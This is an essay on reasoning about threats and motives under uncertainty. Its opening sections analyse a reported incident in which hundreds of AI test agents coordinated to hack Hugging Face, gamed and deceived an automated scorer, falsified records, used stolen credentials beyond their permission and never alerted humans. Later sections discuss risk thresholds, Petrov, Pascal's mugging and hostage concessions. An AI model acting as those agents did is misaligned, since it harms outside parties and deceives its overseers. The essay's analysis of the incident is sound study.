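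The choice of datasets could not show what the intruder wanted from them, because someone looking for answers and someone trying to find out how the test was marked would both open them. HiddenLayer's researchers also concluded that the apparent goal was the solution to the test, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they wrote after both companies had published that explanation. Hugging Face's view was not fully independent either, since OpenAI had contributed to its reconstruction.

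People interpret the same actions differently depending on who the operator is. Schneier, a security expert, asked his readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and thought this would have caused an international crisis. Many people would presumably have thought espionage likely from the start, and the five datasets might not have changed their minds.

### What the agents wrote

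The next evidence came from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports on six days the three spent at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' *chain of thought*, the text a model writes to itself as it works out what to do. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

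To pass, an agent had to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among them.

Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. They did not submit it, because they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the test, would also check how they got the flag. So they looked for information about the scorer that would help them fool it. OpenAI had never included that check, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the flag they had.

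An observer who knew that the agents had the right flags, and that the scorer required nothing else, could have made the plant manager's argument. The agents want to pass, attacking Hugging Face cannot improve their scores, so they will not attack it for that reason. Both premises are true, but the agents acted on a false belief about the scoring, much as Putin acted on a false belief that Ukraine would fall quickly. The observer could hardly have learned of the agents' belief from the logs alone.

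Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's writing | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gaining credentials or useful infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
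| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Restarting the program it was meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classifier judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30% were mainly after solutions or other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent could read another agent's attempt to learn either the answer or how the scorer had treated that attempt.

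In its post of the same day, 26 August, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, while the investigators think the scorer mattered more. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a solution, since an agent that had the flag might still have wanted a way to get it through the specified flaw. But many agents were already confident that their task had no such solution, which supports the investigators' view.

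The next actions of one of the leading agents also support a motive connected with the test. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems helped run the programs the agents had to attack. When other agents found no such connection, it seemed to lose interest, although it could still have gone after plenty of valuable data.

### Why the writing is not a confession

A chain of thought is better evidence of motive than a log, because it can show which of several aims an action served. But a model may not write down everything that affects its choices. These agents were frank about cheating, and those that wanted to tamper with the record of their actions showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. Their openness is some reason to believe what they wrote about the scorer. It is a weaker reason to believe that they rarely tried to deceive people, since an agent hiding something from human readers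 might also leave it out of its chain of thought.

Agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but subtler falsifications would have been harder to spot. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, though the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

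The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The 60% and 30% figures come from this analysis, which they had no time to check carefully.

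OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except the terms of the work, from the report by Wijk and colleagues. They quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning in a private version, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so they paraphrased others. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

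They could not run the model that had done most of the attacking. If they could have, they might have told new agents exactly how the scorer worked and checked whether those agents still tried to break into anything. That experiment would have tested the proposed motive without relying on what the agents wrote about themselves.

### Responses that were right under every motive

Hugging Face did not need to work out what the intruder wanted before responding. By 16 July, before it knew whose agents had broken in, it had closed the security hole they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It had also told the police and advised users to replace their access tokens.

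Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of motive *i*, *B*ᵢ the harm a response would prevent if that motive is the true one, and *c* the cost of the response. The response is worthwhile when

Σ *p*ᵢ*B*ᵢ > *c*

where Σ means adding up over all the motives. If every *B*ᵢ is larger than *c*, this holds whatever the probabilities are, and nobody has to estimate them. Suppose replacing the credentials costs $50,000 and would prevent $5 million of harm by a spy, $2 million by a data thief and $100,000 by a program cheating in a test. It is worth doing in all three cases. Closing the platform for a month at a cost of $3 million would make sense only against the spy, so for that decision the company would need to know how likely a spy was.

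On 13 July some of the remaining agents found that their stolen credentials no longer worked. At least one thought this was a technical fault and decided to wait. Hugging Face had shut them out without having to understand or persuade them. It was also lucky that many of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

OpenAI had missed a chance to act in June. Its technical report says a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity on the company's research network on 27 June, and that staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Knowing that the activity came from a test may have reassured them, but tests can also do damage. A week later the agents' activity knocked out a shared service, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI made repairs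 and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

Replacing credentials could not stop the agents at their source. They were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and only OpenAI could shut them down. Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing who was responsible, but someone had to trace the agents to OpenAI before the runs could end.

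### Whether "motive" and "malicious" fit

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said on 21 July that he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. His claim is about the people at OpenAI, and it could be true whatever the agents' motives were.

Researchers disagreed about how to describe the agents. In *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the system had followed the goal it was given in an unexpected way, with no sign of scheming or of misleading its users. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, was more worried, and said that recent models in general had a greater propensity to "cheat, lie, and scheme to achieve a goal". A month after Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke, the investigators reported on the transcripts and found that at least a fifth of the agents had shown clear interest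 in tampering with their records. The agents had been deceptive, though almost entirely toward an automated scorer.

If a motive is just the goal an operator acts toward, the word fits these agents reasonably well, whether or not they felt anything, because the aim of passing the test explains most of what they did. It is harder to assign a motive to the whole group, as it is with a government, because there were 700 agents and they passed goals to one another. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems, until another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

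In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that 17,600 actions "do not make a rogue AI", and that people should separate what the models did from what the system around them permitted. OpenAI's preliminary experiments support the second point. When OpenAI ran the test with the instructions and software it gives its customers' coding agents, the tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. An explanation based only on the agents' motives would omit the effect of those instructions and software.

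Calling the agents malicious is more doubtful if it means they wanted to hurt Hugging Face, since nothing in the published evidence suggests they did. One decided against restarting or deleting the company's machines because of the ethical risk, though it kept using stolen credentials. But many wrote that the attack went beyond what they were allowed to do. One explained why it would carry on anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to join what it recognised as malicious activity. The investigators found no agent that tried to warn a human in the transcripts they searched.

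Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the internet in 1988. An appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction because he had intended to access computers without permission, even if he had not intended the damage. Prosecutors could not easily apply that reasoning to OpenAI. The intention to enter Hugging Face's systems appears in what its agents wrote, and no one has shown that any OpenAI staff shared it.

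## Deciding when a mistake would be catastrophic

Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials without knowing what the intruder wanted, because doing so took little effort and was useful whatever the motive. Before ordering a response that takes much more money or effort, people need some idea of how likely the harm is. How likely it must be to justify the response depends on what they would lose if they did nothing and the harm occurred.

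### When a probable bluff justifies action

Let *p* be the probability that the harm will happen, *L* the loss it would cause, *C* the cost of a precaution and *r* the fraction of the loss that the precaution would prevent. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, because people pay for the precaution in any case and still risk the part of the loss it can't prevent. The second figure is smaller, and the precaution worth taking, when

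*p* > *C*/(*rL*)

A precaution that costs $1,000 and would prevent half of a $1 million loss is worth taking if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 0.2%. Someone who is 99% sure that a threat is a bluff should still take this precaution, because the remaining 1% is five times the threshold.

Suppose that a night's evacuation would cost the plant manager's company $400,000, that a chlorine release with everyone at home would do $500 million of harm, counting deaths, and that evacuating would prevent 90% of that harm. Evacuating is then worth the cost if the chance of a release is above about 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100. The manager can therefore tell the owners that the engineer is almost certainly bluffing and still ask them to pay for an evacuation.

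*C* has to include road accidents during the evacuation and any false-alarm fatigue afterwards. *r* can be negative, as it was at Omagh, where police led people towards the bomb. The formula compares average losses, so someone unwilling to risk the destruction of a town might act at a lower probability than the formula gives.

Nobody can measure *p* for the engineer, but the manager still has to guess it and compare the guess with the threshold of 0.09%, because leaving everyone at home on Friday night is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which is about warnings of disaster from AI, argues that people who manage risks often have to use imprecise and disputed estimates. It notes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

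### How far to trust a tiny estimate

The manager might answer that his estimate is far below the threshold, because he has reasoned from motive that the chance of a release is one in a million.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is only the probability of the harm if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm, if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm, if unsound) × P(unsound)

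In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The reader's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Suppose the argument from motive is 95% likely to be sound, and the chance of a release is 2% if it is unsound. Then

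0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.001

The manager's estimate has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, which is just enough to justify the evacuation. Nearly all of that probability comes from the second term, so refining the argument until it gave one in a billion would barely lower it.

The 2% is the hardest figure to defend. If the argument from motive fails, the manager is left with the estimate he would have made without it, such as the base rate for people who threaten to release a chemical and have access to it. If that estimate were 20%, as in an earlier made-up example, the total would be 1%.

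Even careful experts make serious mistakes. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Ord and colleagues also describe a safety argument for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, New York, that relied partly on the Earth having survived natural particle collisions in space. But if such collisions had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it, so our survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The accelerator had run for five years before anyone noticed this flaw. Under the corrected argument, the risk was still tiny.

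*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about the Large Hadron Collider. A physicist had put the chance that the collider would create a disastrous black hole at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰, but the chance of a mistake in reaching such an estimate is far larger than that.

Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it can raise the estimate much more than lower it, because there is almost no room below. They accept that their own argument may be wrong, but even a reader who thinks it is 90% likely to be wrong should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

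A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose technicians at the plant are 90% sure that the engineer's password no longer works, for reasons that have nothing to do with his motives. Both arguments then fail only 0.5% of the time. If the risk is still 2% when both fail, the total risk falls to about one in ten thousand, and the evacuation is no longer worthwhile. A second manager who has also concluded that the engineer only wants money would add much less, because the same mistake about his motive would make both managers wrong.

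### Whether the stakes should affect belief

An adviser who reports to the manager may have to say whether there is evidence of preparation, and he can be wrong either way. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

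Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses, since they can report probabilities and leave the decision to the people who have to act. Rudner had already considered this reply, and thought that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) strengthened Rudner's side by looking at choices made before anyone estimates a probability. Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the same rat liver slides three times to find out whether dioxin causes cancer, and they counted different numbers of tumours. Somebody had to decide how to classify the borderline slides. An adviser reading the plant's access log has the same difficulty with a failed login at three in the morning, which might be the engineer or a colleague who mistyped a password.

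The adviser still shouldn't raise his estimate just because the stakes are high. Suppose he thinks the chance of a release is 0.05% but reports 0.5% to be safe. The manager compares this with a threshold that already accounts for the $500 million loss, so the stakes are counted twice and the town evacuates when it shouldn't. If the manager learns of this habit, he will start dividing all the adviser's figures by ten, including the honest ones. Douglas later argued similarly that values may help decide how much uncertainty to tolerate but are not evidence that a claim is true.

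*Pragmatic encroachment* is the stronger thesis that what is at stake for someone can affect whether they know something. Jason Stanley defends it in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) with a case adapted from Keith DeRose. A woman remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. Stanley holds that she knows it will be open this Saturday if little depends on it, but that with the same evidence she doesn't know if she has a bill to pay and will be in serious trouble should the bank be closed. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath reach a similar view from the principle that if you know something, you are justified in acting on it.

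One objection is that stakes should change what people do but not what they believe. On Stanley's view, the manager might not know that the engineer is bluffing until the last bus has left town, even though he learns nothing new about the engineer in the meantime. It seems more natural to say that his evidence is equally good before and after the town empties, but that he can reasonably rely on it only afterward.

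Both sides can agree that the manager has the same evidence and should evacuate at the same probability, but their dispute affects what an adviser should say. If knowing something entitles people to act on it, an adviser who says "we know he's bluffing" is telling the manager to cancel the buses, while one who says "I think there's a 99% chance he's bluffing" is not.

### Petrov and the five missiles

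Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked warnings from satellites watching American missile fields. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false.

Stanislav Petrov explained why he reported the missile alert as a false alarm in The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999). He had often heard that an American attack would be massive, and remembered thinking, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Soviet ground radar showed no missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and flawed. In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he added that the alert had seemed suspiciously clear because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks.

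The reasoning about five missiles is the same as the plant manager's. The Americans would start a nuclear war only to cripple the Soviet Union, five missiles could not do that, so they had not started one. This could have been wrong because the Americans might have aimed five missiles at the Soviet leadership, launched them by accident, or launched hundreds of which the satellite had so far detected five.

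Petrov's knowledge that the system was unreliable may have been a better reason to doubt the alarm than the small number of missiles it reported. Suppose that on any given night there was a 1 in 100,000 chance of an American attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the satellites would report several launches by mistake. If the satellites were certain to detect a real attack, an alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real. If 5% of real attacks and 50% of false alarms would look like five missiles at that point, the count lowers that chance to about 0.1%. On these invented figures, the argument from motive helped, but Petrov could have been 99% sure that the alarm was false without it.

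The other two reasons were weaker. Ground radar can't detect missiles below the horizon, so it would have shown nothing for some minutes even if the missiles were real. A real launch should also pass every check, so a clear alert suggests an error only if real launches usually produce less clear ones.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000) think that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. Near the equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a second satellite to watch the same missile fields from another angle, the kind of independent check that Ord and colleagues recommend.

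Petrov's conclusion was therefore correct, but that is weak evidence that his reasons were good. If the United States had launched five missiles at command posts around Moscow, he would have seen the same screen and could have reasoned in the same way. His reasoning would also be unsafe as a general rule, because an enemy who knew that Soviet officers ignored small attacks could begin with one. Petrov himself told the Post that his decision was partly a guess, and told the BBC that the odds had been 50-50.

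The threshold for confirming the attack was also unusual. Acting on a danger often does much less harm than ignoring it, but a Soviet response to a false alarm might have started a nuclear war. Confirming a real attack would have helped the Soviet Union retaliate, but it would not have saved many of the people targeted. If we count only lives, *C* was enormous and *r* was small, so *C*/(*rL*) may have been greater than 1, in which case no probability of an attack could have justified launching.

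Leaders above Petrov would have made the final decision, and experts disagree about whether he prevented a war. Some think those leaders, with a few minutes to decide, would have retaliated if the warning centre had confirmed an attack. Others argue that several higher command posts would have checked the alarm, and that the Soviet Union planned to launch only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. The interviews also differ. The BBC says he chose not to report the launches to his superiors, but The Washington Post says an alert had already gone to the general staff automatically.

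Governments want retaliation to be likely enough to deter an attack but hard to trigger by mistake. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models this with a group of allies who vote on whether to retaliate. If each of four allies votes to retaliate 90% of the time after a real attack and 10% of the time when there has been none, then requiring only one vote means they almost always respond to a real attack, but also retaliate 34% of the time when there has been no attack. Requiring three votes lowers those rates to 95% and 0.4%. The calculation assumes that the allies judge independently, which Aambø considers highly unlikely. For example, allies who all relied on the satellite that mistook sunlight for missile launches in 1983 would all have received the same false alarm.

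### The one per cent doctrine

In November 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani scientists might be helping al Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that this was true, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response", according to the journalist Ron Suskind, who reads out his account in PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*.

The threshold formula supports acting on a 1% risk, but not treating it as a certainty. A nuclear explosion in a city might do $1 trillion of damage, so a response that halved a 1% risk would be worth up to $5 billion. Questioning the scientists and pressing Pakistan's government cost far less. But if officials treat the 1% as a certainty, the same response would seem to be worth $500 billion, and they could spend a hundred times too much.

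The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* criticizes the one percent doctrine for separating analysis from action and making mere suspicion the standard. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) argues that the Bush administration did not treat every 1% threat as certain, and that it used the doctrine to justify ignoring analysis it did not want. If more dangers pass the 1% test than a government can respond to, it must be choosing among them on some other basis.

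The response to a threat can also carry a 1% risk of disaster. An invasion might start a wider war or scatter the weapons it was meant to capture. If a government treated those possibilities as certain too, the doctrine would require it both to invade and not to invade. In practice, a government can apply the doctrine to the enemy's weapons and forget to apply it to its own plans. The invasion of Iraq shows how much harm a false alarm can then cause.

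### Pascal's mugging

A worse problem with the threshold formula is that the threshold approaches zero as *L* grows, so a large enough threat seems to justify almost any response, however unlikely the threat is to be carried out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying. But if there is any chance that he isn't, he can make the expected deaths outweigh five dollars by naming a big enough number. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, the mugger has forgotten his weapon and gets Pascal's wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

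One answer is that the probability should fall as the claim grows. The mugger can name a larger number as easily as a smaller one, so the number isn't evidence of what he can do. If the chance that he can and will kill *N* people is *k*/*N* for some small constant *k*, the expected number of deaths is *k* whatever number he names, and he gains nothing by exaggerating. This seems right for strangers who claim magic powers, but not for every threat, because a tank of toxic gas that could kill ten people might kill a thousand if the wind changed.

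Some philosophers instead cap the badness they assign to any outcome. The mugger's larger numbers then stop mattering, but so does the difference between two catastrophes near the cap. Others would ignore any probability below some tiny cut-off, but a person who did this could accept a million such risks, which together might make disaster likely.

Ord and colleagues argue that when an act has no plausible way of causing a disaster, *not* doing it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel. This is their reply to a related complaint, that their method would forbid everything because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The risks may also cancel in the mugger's case, since some other being might punish everyone who gives in to him. They don't cancel in the engineer's case, because everyone knows how an open valve releases chlorine, and keeping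 the town empty for a night doesn't create an equal danger elsewhere.

None of these answers is generally accepted, but judging a real threat rarely depends on them. A threshold of 0.09% is higher than the probability of many risks that people insure against. *Big Bang, Low Bar* dismisses the comparison with Pascal's mugging on similar grounds, saying that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny.

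The mugger example also shows how paying differs from other precautions. An evacuation gives the engineer nothing, but if the owners are known to pay whenever the expected loss exceeds the demand, anyone who can frighten them a little can make money.

### Refusing in advance

Schelling's work on commitment suggests that a target can deter a threat by making itself unable to give in. If the threatener knows this, he has no reason to make the threat. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling argues more generally that a bargainer can gain by giving up his own freedom to yield. The target must give up that freedom before it receives the demand, because once a kidnapper has a hostage, for example, he knows the family would rather pay.

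The US government has had a policy of making no concessions to terrorists since 1973, when President Nixon publicly rejected the demands of Palestinian gunmen holding American diplomats in Khartoum. The gunmen killed two Americans and a Belgian hours later. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, explains why such a policy may fail to deter kidnappers. They may not know about it, or may not believe it, since the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. Most importantly, they may not care, because they can get publicity or a family's money whatever the government does.

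People who are already hostages can suffer because of the policy. A 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which Jenkins cites, found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. Jenkins thinks the groups' hatred of the United States explains much of the difference. But France was also an enemy of these groups, and its citizens were much more likely to come home.

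### Do concessions bring more kidnappings?

A government might accept those deaths if refusing prevented many later kidnappings. Researchers disagree about whether it does.

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compared groups of countries that differ in how often they concede. It estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013. In the later years, according to Jenkins, kidnappers won concessions in about 11% of cases involving Americans and 24% of cases involving citizens of ten countries with a reputation for paying.

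Loertscher and Milton found little sign that jihadist groups chose hostages by nationality. In a 2017 study of 1,185 Western hostages, Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens kidnapped. The database that Jenkins uses lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, the most of any nationality, followed by 149 of Britons, although their governments have the firmest policies against paying. These totals are weak evidence because they don't account for how many people from each country were living or travelling in dangerous places.

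The early cases in South America are mixed too. Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. These concessions seem to have encouraged kidnappers to ask for more. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to negotiate. When Argentina's government took a hard line, guerrillas turned to companies, which paid. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries, which Jenkins attributes mainly to the destruction of the groups responsible, often by brutal means.

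The studies may conflict less than they seem. A ransom could encourage a group to kidnap more foreigners of every nationality, either because it has learned that kidnapping pays or because it can now afford more guns and guards. Comparing countries would not reveal this effect, since the danger would rise for all of them. Loertscher and Milton allow for this possibility, but it can't fully reconcile the studies, because Brandt and colleagues also credit the American and British refusals with preventing some kidnappings of those countries' citizens. Brandt and colleagues' estimate is itself open to doubt, because a group growing in strength may win more concessions and take more hostages without the first causing the second.

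Jenkins judges that the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing them deters it, although he admits to being "on soft ground". Concessions could encourage kidnapping even if refusing them does little to deter it. A government that has paid for years may have taught kidnappers to expect money. If it suddenly refuses, the main result may be that hostages are killed before kidnappers believe the policy has changed.

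Whether a concession saves lives can depend on its effect on future victims. Suppose that paying lowers a hostage's chance of being killed from 50% to 10%, which saves 0.4 lives on average, and that one in five future hostages will die. Paying then does more harm than good if it causes more than two extra kidnappings. The percentages from Brandt and colleagues don't give the number of extra kidnappings per ransom, so we can't tell from them whether paying for a particular hostage would do more harm than good.

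### Precaution, delay, testing and concession

Besides evacuating or paying, the plant manager could wait a day while technicians check whether the password works, or ask the engineer to prove his access by changing a harmless display in the control room. Each of these options depends on a different probability.

Waiting for a check is worthwhile if the check is likely to save more than the delay risks. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the technicians will find that the password no longer works, which would save the $400,000 cost of evacuating. The check is then worth $240,000 on average. If the engineer released the gas during the wait, the town would lose the $450 million that evacuating would have saved. Waiting makes sense only if the chance of a release that day is below about 0.05%. The chance may well be that low on Tuesday, when the deadline is Friday. Petrov had much less time.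 Satellites gave the Soviet Union perhaps 30 minutes' warning and ground radar perhaps 15, according to Forden and colleagues, so waiting for the radar would have used up about half the warning time.

Asking for proof might provoke the engineer into a release. Suppose the owners would otherwise pay the $5 million, and the test has a 50% chance of showing that he can't get in. The test then saves them $2.5 million on average. With everyone at home, a release costs $500 million, so the manager should ask only if the chance of provoking one is below 0.5%. With the town empty, a release costs $50 million and the limit rises to 5%.

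A concession has the same kind of threshold as a precaution, with an extra cost. Let *k* be the payment, *E* the expected cost of the later threats it encourages and *s* the fraction of the remaining danger that it removes. Paying is worthwhile when

*p* > (*k* + *E*)/(*sL*)

If *k* is $5 million, *E* is $10 million and *s* is 80%, the owners of a plant next to a full town should pay if *p* is above 3.75%. Once the town is empty, *L* falls to $50 million, and they should pay only if *p* is above 37.5%.

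| Response | What the manager has to estimate | Town full | Town evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | Chance of a release if the owners refuse to pay | Above 0.09% | Already done |
| Wait a day for the password check | Chance of a release during that day | Below 0.05% | Evacuation already paid for |
| Ask for proof of access | Chance that asking provokes a release | Below 0.5% | Below 5% |
| Pay | Chance of a release if the owners refuse to pay | Above 3.75% | Above 37.5% |

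A 10% chance of a release would justify paying if the town were full and its residents couldn't be evacuated. Since buses are available, the manager should evacuate them and refuse to pay. An argument about whether to "take the threat seriously" can obscure the choice between evacuating and paying, because people who favor either one will say yes.

If paying encouraged no later threats, *E* would be zero, and the owners of the evacuated plant should pay if they put the chance of a release above 12.5%, instead of 37.5%. The disagreement between Brandt and colleagues and their critics affects the owners' decision only if the owners' estimate falls between those two figures.
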